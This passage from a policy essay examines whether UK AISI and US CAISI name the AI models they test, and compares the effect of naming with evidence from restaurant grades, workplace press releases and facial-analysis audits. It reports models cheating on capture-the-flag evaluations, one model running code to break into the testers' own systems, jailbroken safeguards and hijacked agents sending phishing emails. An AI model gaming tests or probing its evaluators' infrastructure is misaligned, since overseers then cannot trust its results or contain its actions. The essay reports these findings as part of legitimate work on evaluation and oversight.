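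Neither report could have influenced a release through public pressure on the developer, because the Sonnet report appeared 28 days after the model and the o1 report 13 days after. Part of the o1 report seems to have been written before the release, since it refers to protections that "will be implemented" in the public version. Customers who read the o1 system card on release day would have learned that both governments had tested the model, but OpenAI noted in the card that these evaluations were "not included in this report".

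The private findings came early enough that the companies could, in principle, have acted on them, but the institutes didn't report what either company did. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic fixed anything before release, decided that the remaining risk was acceptable or ran out of time. The December report didn't help answer this because it gave new scores for the released Sonnet's abilities but not for its safeguards.

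### Why the reports can't be compared directly with May 2024

The two joint reports differed from the May exercise in much more than the names:

| | May 2024 results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet report | OpenAI o1 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK AISI | US AISI and UK AISI | US AISI and UK AISI |
| Number of models | Five | One, plus three for comparison | One, plus four for comparison |
| Released when tested? | Yes | No | No |
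| Developer's consent | Probably not needed | Given under voluntary agreements | Given under voluntary agreements |
| Comparison | Between the five unnamed models | With named models from Anthropic and OpenAI | With named models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Timing of publication | The month after the tests, with all the models already on sale | 28 days after release | 13 days after release |
| Safeguards results | Four of the five models | Yes | None |
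| Detail | Blog post | Summary and 47-page technical report | Summary and 34-page technical report |
| Names | Colours only | Developer, model and version number | Developer, model and release date |

Only some of the improvements in the later reports, such as the version number and the chance for outsiders to repeat a test on the same product, depended on naming the model. UK AISI could have published a long technical report on Purple, with separate scores for every challenge, without saying whose model it was, though so much detail would have made Purple easier to identify.

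The comparison is even less useful for working out whether naming makes developers act. If Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after November 2024, it might have been responding to the publicity, the private findings, the US government's involvement or its own research. Nor can any such response be compared with what the developers of the five coloured models did after May, because nobody outside knows what they did.

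The institutes may have had little choice about naming these two models. Each report covered a single new model, and both developers mentioned the government tests in their launch documents. If a report had described an unnamed model released on October 22, readers would have known which one it was. UK AISI did have a choice in May, when it tested five models that were already on sale.

The two named reports may also reflect a selection effect. TIME revealed in January 2025 that UK AISI had also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, which nobody had previously reported. Two people familiar with that test told the magazine that it had found no significant new risks. The two named reports covered companies that had signed agreements with the US government and publicly praised the arrangement, so they're weak evidence about how a less willing developer would react to being named.

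### How people responded

TIME credited UK AISI with carrying out "world-class AI safety testing within a government" and with winning the industry's respect. But it found no proof yet that the testing had made AI systems safer, partly because the institute often didn't disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the magazine, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and said this constraint was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

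The same article shows how easily named scores turn into a ranking. TIME reported that Claude was better than any other model the institutes had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. The new Sonnet did have the highest averages in the November report, but it led the old Sonnet by only two percentage points on UK AISI's software tasks, and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the old model on its machine-learning problems.

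The sharpest criticism came from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, and was aimed at the model rather than the testers. The group argued that the Sonnet report revealed "a terrible combination" of dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms. In any other industry, it wrote, a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and later versions delayed. It also noted that Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors, and asked what risks the less careful companies were creating.

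The group was right about the safeguards, since jailbreaks defeated them in most cases. But its account of the biology results was more alarming than the evidence supported. The new Sonnet did slightly better than experts in one of the five categories and clearly worse in three, on multiple-choice questions that didn't cover biological weapons. UK AISI's May results also weaken the recall comparison. They suggested that the leading alternatives were similarly easy to jailbreak, so withdrawing Sonnet would mostly have sent its users to those models.

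Unlike critics of the May results, the Center for AI Policy had a named product, a named company and a bad result to work with, but it didn't ask Anthropic to fix anything in particular. Its main demand was that Congress formally authorise US AISI and let it continue its work.

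## Whose models have government testers named since 2025?

After two reports in late 2024 that named the models tested, UK AISI published the much larger *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025 without identifying any models. AISI began naming models regularly in 2026, sometimes when the results were bad. CAISI has named models throughout, but nearly all of its published evaluations are of Chinese models.

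### The Trends Report

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as an accessible summary intended to "cut through hype and misinformation". The report draws on two years of tests covering more than 30 models, but the AI Security Institute wrote in the appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies." The institute wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. Many of the report's charts therefore track the best score that any model had reached by a given date.

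Anonymized publication works well for capabilities. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and two years later the best ones completed half. A minister deciding how quickly to prepare for AI-assisted hacking can use those figures without knowing which company made which model.

Anonymizing results works less well for safeguards. The evidence that universal jailbreaks went from taking minutes to taking hours comes from two leading systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes to break the first system's protections against biological misuse using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break those of the second, "Model B". Without names, readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or a more careful company released its model later.

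UK AISI attributed most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, which implies that the developers of those systems had done too little. The report doesn't name these developers, though the same chapter names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that had added new protections before safeguards improved.

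### UK AISI starts naming models regularly

UK AISI still named some models in 2025. Three weeks before the Trends Report, it reported findings from alignment tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. These tests look for signs that a model acts against its users' or developers' intentions. In spring 2026, UK AISI published separate cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

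Results like these are hard to classify as good or bad for the developer. A model that can break into a corporate network is dangerous, but the same result shows customers that it's very capable, so developers may not mind being named.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which UK AISI published on 21 July 2026, was much less flattering. Models attempted capture-the-flag challenges under set rules, and UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the task's scope to reach its goal. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that weren't targets or probed the test software to see whether it leaked the answer. Another language model checked the records of each run for cheating and probably missed some cases, so the published rates are minimums.

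All five models cheated in some runs. UK AISI put the rates in a chart, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported the figures, each based on 475 runs:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
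| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

All three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model. Readers could make this comparison only because UK AISI named the models. A rate based on 475 runs has a margin of error of about three percentage points even if the runs are independent, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

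UK AISI didn't rank the companies in its text. It wrote that cheating didn't clearly rise or fall as models became more capable, and that training methods probably had a large influence. It also warned that cheating didn't necessarily mean a model intended to deceive. When the testers asked the models about their behavior, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

The study named five models but didn't identify the model responsible for the most alarming event it described. In a misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems, and it set off a security alert. UK AISI called it only "the model tested", so readers couldn't find out whose model it was.

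The study also relied on access that developers could refuse. UK AISI quoted raw reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a task, from GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview. It lacked full access to this text for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of part of the analysis. It therefore published adverse findings about named companies while depending on them for some of its evidence. However, every model cheated, so neither company had to explain why it alone had failed.

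Earlier that July, UK AISI had published its comparison of open-weight and closed models. In its summary, UK AISI named the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but referred to the others only as "frontier closed models". *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted UK AISI as calling the comparison "our first public analysis" of how far open models trailed in cyber abilities (Clark, 2026). The Trends Report had used outside data to estimate a similar gap in general abilities.

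By December 2026, UK AISI was naming the most capable models in its reports on dangerous abilities. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covered those two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no route deliberately left open for an attacker, and its design had gone through a security review, so a model had to find a weakness that the designers hadn't planned. According to the title of the accompanying blog post, both Astra models solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range to date.

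The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and UK AISI warned that the results didn't reflect the public versions. UK AISI had explained in its August 2026 incident report that it could disable such filters because it was a "trusted testing partner". The Zero Energy report is therefore an attributed result that depended on OpenAI's cooperation. But it measured what the models could do without their safeguards and left out the question that could embarrass OpenAI, which is how hard it would be for a criminal to get past them.

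### CAISI names Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and release the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluation, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the company's models are open-weight.

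DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

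The announcement gave the 8% as a single figure for "U.S. reference models". Such an average could hide another model like Green, so a customer choosing between American products would learn little from it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". A government that uses its test results to promote its own industry has a reason to be more specific about foreign failures than domestic ones. That motive makes the missing detail about American models harder to excuse, though it doesn't make the DeepSeek results wrong.

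CAISI was more even-handed in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report, published in December 2025, gave separate capability scores for named American and Chinese models. Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, where GPT-5 scored 91.8%, and 84.3% on another, where Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7%. CAISI still concluded that Kimi trailed leading American models in cyber and software work. It also found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

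CAISI's later evaluations followed a similar format. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* described it as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. In July, CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

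The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment named those two American models when it compared capabilities. On safeguards, it said GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than "reference U.S. models", which it again did not name. But CAISI also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

The British and American testers worked together again on Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They ran it through the same simulated 32-step attack that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had completed by May. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5.

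Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The joint report says that four closed models had done so before, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts, but doesn't name them. Readers can identify two of the four, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from UK AISI's earlier reports. The joint report is more direct about Moonshot, saying that its safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting offensive cyber operations. It has no equivalent finding for the American models because the testers had switched off their safeguards for the comparison.

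### What has CAISI published about American models?

CAISI has agreements with several American developers, but its published evaluations since 2025 have mostly used those developers' models for comparison. NIST's list of the centre's news includes evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but no report devoted to an American model after the one on o1 in December 2024. The list is evidence of a strong imbalance, though it may be incomplete and such a report could exist.

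CAISI's remit from NIST has the same imbalance, since it includes searching for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. CAISI has no published duty to report what it finds in its voluntary tests of American models.

In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern about the Trump administration's AI security framework, which the administration had declined to make public. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework restricts publication of results on American models or whether CAISI chooses not to publish them.

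### Why the international network left out names

Several governments with testing institutes also run joint exercises through an international network. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) described the first one, in November 2024. The British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and named it. They used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The tests carried little risk of embarrassing Meta, and the institutes thought two of them were probably too easy for current models.

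The institutes wanted to find out whether different governments would get the same results for the same model. At first, Singapore measured 89.9% on the mathematics test and the United States measured 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and found differences in how they extracted the model's answers and how long they let it write. After Singapore corrected its setup, its score rose to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, where the teams had deliberately written their instructions differently, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%.

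A later exercise on AI agents hid the models' identities. UK AISI announced it in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission, but not the United States. In the Singapore-led part, participants gave two models tasks in nine languages involving fraud or leaks of private information. They called the models Model A, a large closed model, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one. Two more models, C and D, graded the answers, and people then checked the grading.

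Seah and colleagues wrote that results were "not the primary focus" because methods for testing agents were so new. The pilot supports that caution, since a model's score could move by several points when another government ran the same test. Problems specific to agents included that the tools in the fraud and privacy tests were simulated and that it wasn't always clear what a safe response should be. A model could fail a task because it was dangerous, or only because it couldn't use the tool.

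But testers can name models even when results are uncertain. The network had named Llama in the pilot, where its scores were also unreliable, and the participants could have named Model B without its developer's help. So many governments may have found it easier to agree without names, though Seah and colleagues don't give that as a reason.

### The publications compared

The table covers the main publications discussed here. "Consent" means that the tested model's developer gave permission or special access. Some entries are inferences from how the testers used the model.

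| Date | Publisher | Models | Format | Consent needed? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | International network | Models A to D | Anonymized | Probably not | Mainly about methods |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Attributed | No | Adverse |
| 12 December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Attributed | No | Mixed |
| 18 December 2025 | UK AISI | More than 30 | Aggregate, with some anonymized results | For some models | Rising abilities, weak safeguards |
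| April 2026 | UK AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Attributed | Probably | Strong cyber abilities |
| Spring 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-5.5 | Attributed | Probably | Strong cyber abilities |
| Spring 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attributed | No | Mixed |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against closed models | Attributed for the open models | No, for the open models | Narrowing gap in cyber abilities |
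| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Attributed | No | Mixed |
| 21 July 2026 | UK AISI | Three OpenAI and two Anthropic models | Attributed | For at least some | Adverse |
| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Attributed | Probably not | Mostly adverse |
| 28 September 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Attributed | Probably | Adverse |
| 1 December 2026 | UK AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Attributed | Yes | Strong cyber abilities |

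### Do testers avoid naming models when the news is bad?

Much of the table fits the expectation that testers name models most freely when they don't need the developer's consent, or when they are measuring an ability rather than exposing a fault. Both governments named Chinese open-weight models and criticised their safeguards. UK AISI also named OpenAI and Anthropic models in its reports on cyber abilities, but the Trends Report did not name the developers with weak safeguards.

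The rule is only a rough tendency, and UK AISI has broken it more than once since the summer of 2026. The July 2026 cheating study reported a fault in named models, even though it relied partly on special access. UK AISI's September finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models is another exception. The network made the opposite exception when it kept Model B anonymous, since it could have named an open-weight model without asking anyone.

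UK AISI may be more cautious about naming models with weak safeguards than models that behave badly. The security argument for hiding Green's name applies to weak safeguards, whereas reporting that a model cheats on tests gives criminals little help. However, the Trends Report appeared before the cheating study and the GPT-6 Astra simulations, so UK AISI may instead have become more willing to name models over time. Some jailbreak results have also been published with the model's name, as in the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent.

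CAISI's reports on single models cover Chinese open-weight systems, which it can test without permission and has orders to write about. This makes it hard to tell whether CAISI names these models because it doesn't need the developers' consent or because they are Chinese. A critical report on an American open-weight model would help show which factor matters more. CAISI came closest in its Kimi K2 evaluation, where OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.2% on a cyber test, behind Kimi's 50.5%. However, gpt-oss was included for comparison, and a low score for hacking ability is not much of a safety criticism.

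All of this evidence comes from results that somebody chose to publish. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". It had evaluated more than 30 models by then, but the titles and summaries of its blog posts had named only five as test subjects. The other results may have been dull or too sensitive to publish, or developers may have objected to their release. If developers objected mainly to the worst results, the published record would make testers look more willing to name a model with a serious fault than they are.

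## Does being named make organisations improve? Evidence from inspections, ratings and audits

Governments haven't been testing AI models for long, so most of the evidence on whether naming works comes from other fields. Public authorities and researchers have published bad results about named restaurants, workplaces, hospitals and software companies, and others have measured what happened next. The organisations often improved, but sometimes little changed besides the published score.

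### How a name could lead to a repair

For naming to get a fault fixed, four things have to happen:

1. Someone publishes the finding, and people notice it.
2. An audience can tie the finding to a particular organisation.
3. That audience can impose a cost, for example by buying from a rival.
4. The organisation finds it cheaper to fix the fault than to bear the cost.

Anonymized publication breaks this chain at the second step, as happened with Green in UK AISI's May 2024 results. The chain can also break after a tester publishes a name. Customers may never see the result, or every rival product may have the same fault. The repair may cost more than the bad publicity, or the organisation may find it cheaper to raise its score without fixing anything.

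A developer can also fix a fault after a private report, without public pressure. The useful comparison is therefore between organisations the public can identify and similar ones that received their results privately, but few studies make this comparison.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80–89 a B and 70–79 a C. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers hadn't usually seen the results, so the rule was close to a switch from private reports to attributed publication.

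Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of the county's restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but much of the rise came from changes in how inspectors calculated them. After allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display had raised scores by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Scores rose by 3.25 points in cities where display was voluntary, although restaurant owners there may have expected it to become compulsory soon.

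Customers also responded to the grades. Before grading, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones. For an average restaurant, an A increased revenue by nearly $15,000 a year.

Scores could also have risen because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie answered that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%, which generous inspectors couldn't explain. This became the study's most influential finding. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) identified later debates about adopting restaurant grades, and officials and commentators had cited the finding in 61% of them.

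The evidence that Los Angeles's restaurant grades reduced foodborne illness hasn't held up well. Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. The main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, whether or not a county had changed its grading. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with about 20% in Los Angeles. When they applied the original study's method to the rest of Southern California, they found much the same apparent effect there.

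Jin and Leslie defended their original conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019). Los Angeles still showed a clear decline compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That's possible, but it would be odd if the grades had affected Orange County more than Los Angeles itself. The end of the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation.

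Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and offered no evidence against them. Restaurants got better grades and customers rewarded them, but it's less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, and some of that rise could be due to lenient inspectors.

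Customers also have to see a score when they're choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, measured the effect of showing the city's hygiene scores on Yelp. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. This suggests that a jailbreak rate deep inside a long technical report would influence few customers, even if the report names the model.

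### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 states and can inspect only a tiny share of the workplaces it covers. In May 2009 it adopted a standard rule of sending a press release to local newspapers and the trade press if an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

This cutoff created a natural experiment. A workplace fined $39,000 probably had much the same problems as one fined $41,000, and inspectors had told both employers what was wrong, but only the second got a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to estimate how the publicity affected other employers. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. They also had fewer injuries, which suggests they had become safer,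 not just better at passing inspections.

Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a conservative figure of at least 40. The number evidently depends a lot on the method, but even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

Employers improved where labour unions were strong but showed no improvement where unions were weak, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper. Workers probably used the publicity to demand safer conditions. If employers had only feared more inspections, those in areas with weak unions should have reacted too.

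This is strong evidence that naming can change behaviour, but it is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the 73% figure is for the neighbours of the named workplace, not the workplace itself, and there are only a few leading AI developers to deter. Second, OSHA's press releases also announced fines for breaking the law, while neither UK AISI nor CAISI can fine a developer, so a bad report from them is a weaker threat.

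### Report cards for heart surgeons

Publishing scores can also make things worse. New York and Pennsylvania issued public "report cards" on patients' outcomes after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined the effects using national records from Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people.

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. After the report cards were introduced, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover, according to a University of Bristol summary of the study. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues found that overall the cards led to greater use of medical resources and worse health, particularly for sicker patients.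 They concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, "at least in the short run".

Keeping the results private might have avoided this, but it might also have removed the pressure to improve. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) looked at this study and another on the same question. It concluded that report cards improve care only when the public can see them, and that this is also when surgeons start avoiding risky patients. The two effects are hard to separate because patients and surgeons are choosing each other at the same time.

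An AI developer could respond to a published safeguards score in a similar way. Suppose a government reported how often each model answered dangerous questions about biology. The easiest way to improve the score might be to make the model refuse most biology questions, including harmless ones. Students and doctors would then lose a useful tool. Testers could discourage this by also publishing how often each model refused harmless questions.

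### The facial-analysis audits

The closest precedent for naming AI models is a series of audits of commercial software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out the first, *Gender Shades*, on products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++). They used photographs of 1,270 people, with a better balance of sexes and skin tones than earlier test sets. According to Communications of the ACM, the products were about 99% accurate for white men but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women. The companies have long since replaced or withdrawn the versions tested.

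The auditors didn't need permission, because they used the products as any paying software developer could. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a copy of the paper that didn't name them, and told them when the results would become public. They published the results with the companies' names in February 2018, and the *New York Times* covered them.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference in error rate between the groups that each product classified worst and best.

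| Company | Named in first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

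All three named companies had released new versions that improved most for darker-skinned women, the group their earlier versions had served worst. Kairos and Amazon still had gaps about as wide as those of the named companies before the audit.

Raji and Buolamwini attribute the response partly to competition. When an audit names several rivals, each company knows that the others have seen its result and may fix their own products first. Companies face less of this pressure when an audit covers only one of them, and none when it is anonymous.

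The comparison is seriously weakened because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. It also covered only five companies, and the auditors hadn't assigned them to the two groups at random. They added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Communications of the ACM cautioned that the follow-up "does not prove" that the first audit caused the improvements.

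The audit probably caused some of the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and the biggest gains were for the group the auditors had highlighted. The pattern of gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because the products already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men and had little room to improve there.

It's harder to tell whether being named caused the improvements. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the public naming. Two weeks is little time to retrain and release a product, so IBM had probably started work before it was publicly named, though it knew that publication was coming. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months to release theirs.

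### Why "not audited" is different from "audited but anonymous"

Amazon and Kairos are not equivalent to companies whose names the auditors had withheld, because the first audit hadn't covered them and the auditors had no results to send them. A company in an anonymous audit can still receive its own results, as Green's developer did from UK AISI in 2024. The 2018 comparison therefore measures the combined effect of being tested, being told the results and being named. To isolate the effect of naming, auditors would have to test a group of companies, give all of them their results privately and then publish the names of only some, preferably chosen at random.

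*Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012) is an older study and a better example of anonymity. It tested face-matching software on about 100,000 police mugshots from a Florida county. It named the three commercial products, from Cognitec, PittPatt and Neurotechnology, but hid which results belonged to which. All three were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. A 2016 report quoted by Law & Crime put the difference in accuracy between African Americans and Caucasians at 5–10%.

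In the spring of 2016, more than three years after that study came out, researchers interviewed two leading suppliers of face recognition to American police forces. According to Undark, engineers at neither company could point to a test that explicitly checked for racial bias. They said they trained their software on varied photographs and assumed this was enough.

The contrast with IBM's 66 days is weak evidence that anonymity was to blame. The two suppliers may not have been among the three whose products Klare and colleagues tested. The study appeared in an engineering journal, whereas *Gender Shades* was publicised through a video, a website and a national newspaper. And since all three products had the same weakness, the police couldn't have avoided it by changing supplier, even if they had known which product each result came from.

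### Did the companies fix the fault or the score?

The error rate for IBM's new version depended heavily on who calculated it. IBM reported 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had built its own version of the test and counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors had counted every answer. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

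Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, checked whether the improvements went beyond the original test. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on new photographs of 80 celebrities. By then auditors had publicly named Microsoft and Amazon, but not Clarifai, for errors in classifying gender. On that task, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai.

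Amazon's result is the most encouraging of these. In August 2018, when no published audit had covered Amazon on this task, it had the widest gap of the five companies. A year later, it had almost no gap. The two tests used different photographs, so the scores aren't directly comparable. However, Clarifai's wide gap on the newer celebrity photographs suggests that the second test wasn't simply too easy. Microsoft and Amazon did well on these new photographs, so they had done more than memorise the original ones.

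They did much worse at estimating age, which the earlier audits hadn't covered. Both had gaps of about 29 percentage points, compared with 11 for Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggested that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. That's plausible, but nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they may also have shrunk. Clarifai's smaller gap doesn't mean it performed well, because it got the age wrong for nearly half of the photographs.

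An organisation can make a real improvement in the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues pointed out that sorting faces into male and female excludes transgender and non-binary people, however accurate the software is. They also criticised how companies collect more varied photographs. IBM had assembled a large set of face photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people pictured.

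The first audit didn't solve the wider problem of biased face recognition. NIST later tested software that matches faces to identities and found that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people, had been linked to mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

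### Which conditions hold for AI models?

Naming seems to have worked best when people could compare organisations on the same scale. Los Angeles diners could compare restaurants' letter grades at a glance, and the facial-analysis auditors tested every product on the same photographs. Government AI testers sometimes put models on a common scale, as UK AISI did in its 2026 study of cheating. Safeguards scores are harder to compare if the testers tuned a separate attack to each model.

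Customers can often switch AI models fairly easily, especially businesses that use them through an API, but it's less clear that a bad safety result gives them a reason to. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C grade for hygiene risks getting ill, whereas the people harmed by a jailbroken chatbot are usually strangers to the company paying for it. Some customers may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

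The facial-analysis case suggests that this problem can be overcome. The people whom the software misclassified were mostly not its buyers, yet all three named companies updated their products. Pressure can come from journalists, campaigners and rivals, or from workers, as it apparently did after OSHA's press releases. AI developers compete hard for skilled staff, so their employees might have similar influence, though none of these studies tested that.

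Whether the developer can fix the fault depends on what the testers found. Green's willingness to answer dangerous questions without a jailbreak was probably fixable, since other models available at the time refused far more often. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, and developers have made them slower to find without eliminating them. A developer may not want to remove strong hacking ability, because it overlaps with the programming skills that customers pay for. Naming the model with the strongest hacking ability yet might warn its users and alarm ministers, but it probably gives the developer little reason to make the next one weaker at hacking.

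AI tests are in one respect harder to game than surgical report cards, because testers can keep their questions and attacks secret, and a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But a developer can still concentrate on the subjects it knows governments test, as Microsoft and Amazon may have done with gender and age. Leslie, who studied restaurant grades with Jin, was not confident that grades would work everywhere. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong for them.

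Selection is harder to prevent. Los Angeles restaurants couldn't refuse an inspection, and the facial-analysis companies couldn't easily stop auditors from buying access. But surgeons could turn away the patients most likely to worsen their scores. A developer that grants access voluntarily is more like the surgeons, because it can decide which unreleased models the government tests.

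## What did AI developers do after government testers named their models?

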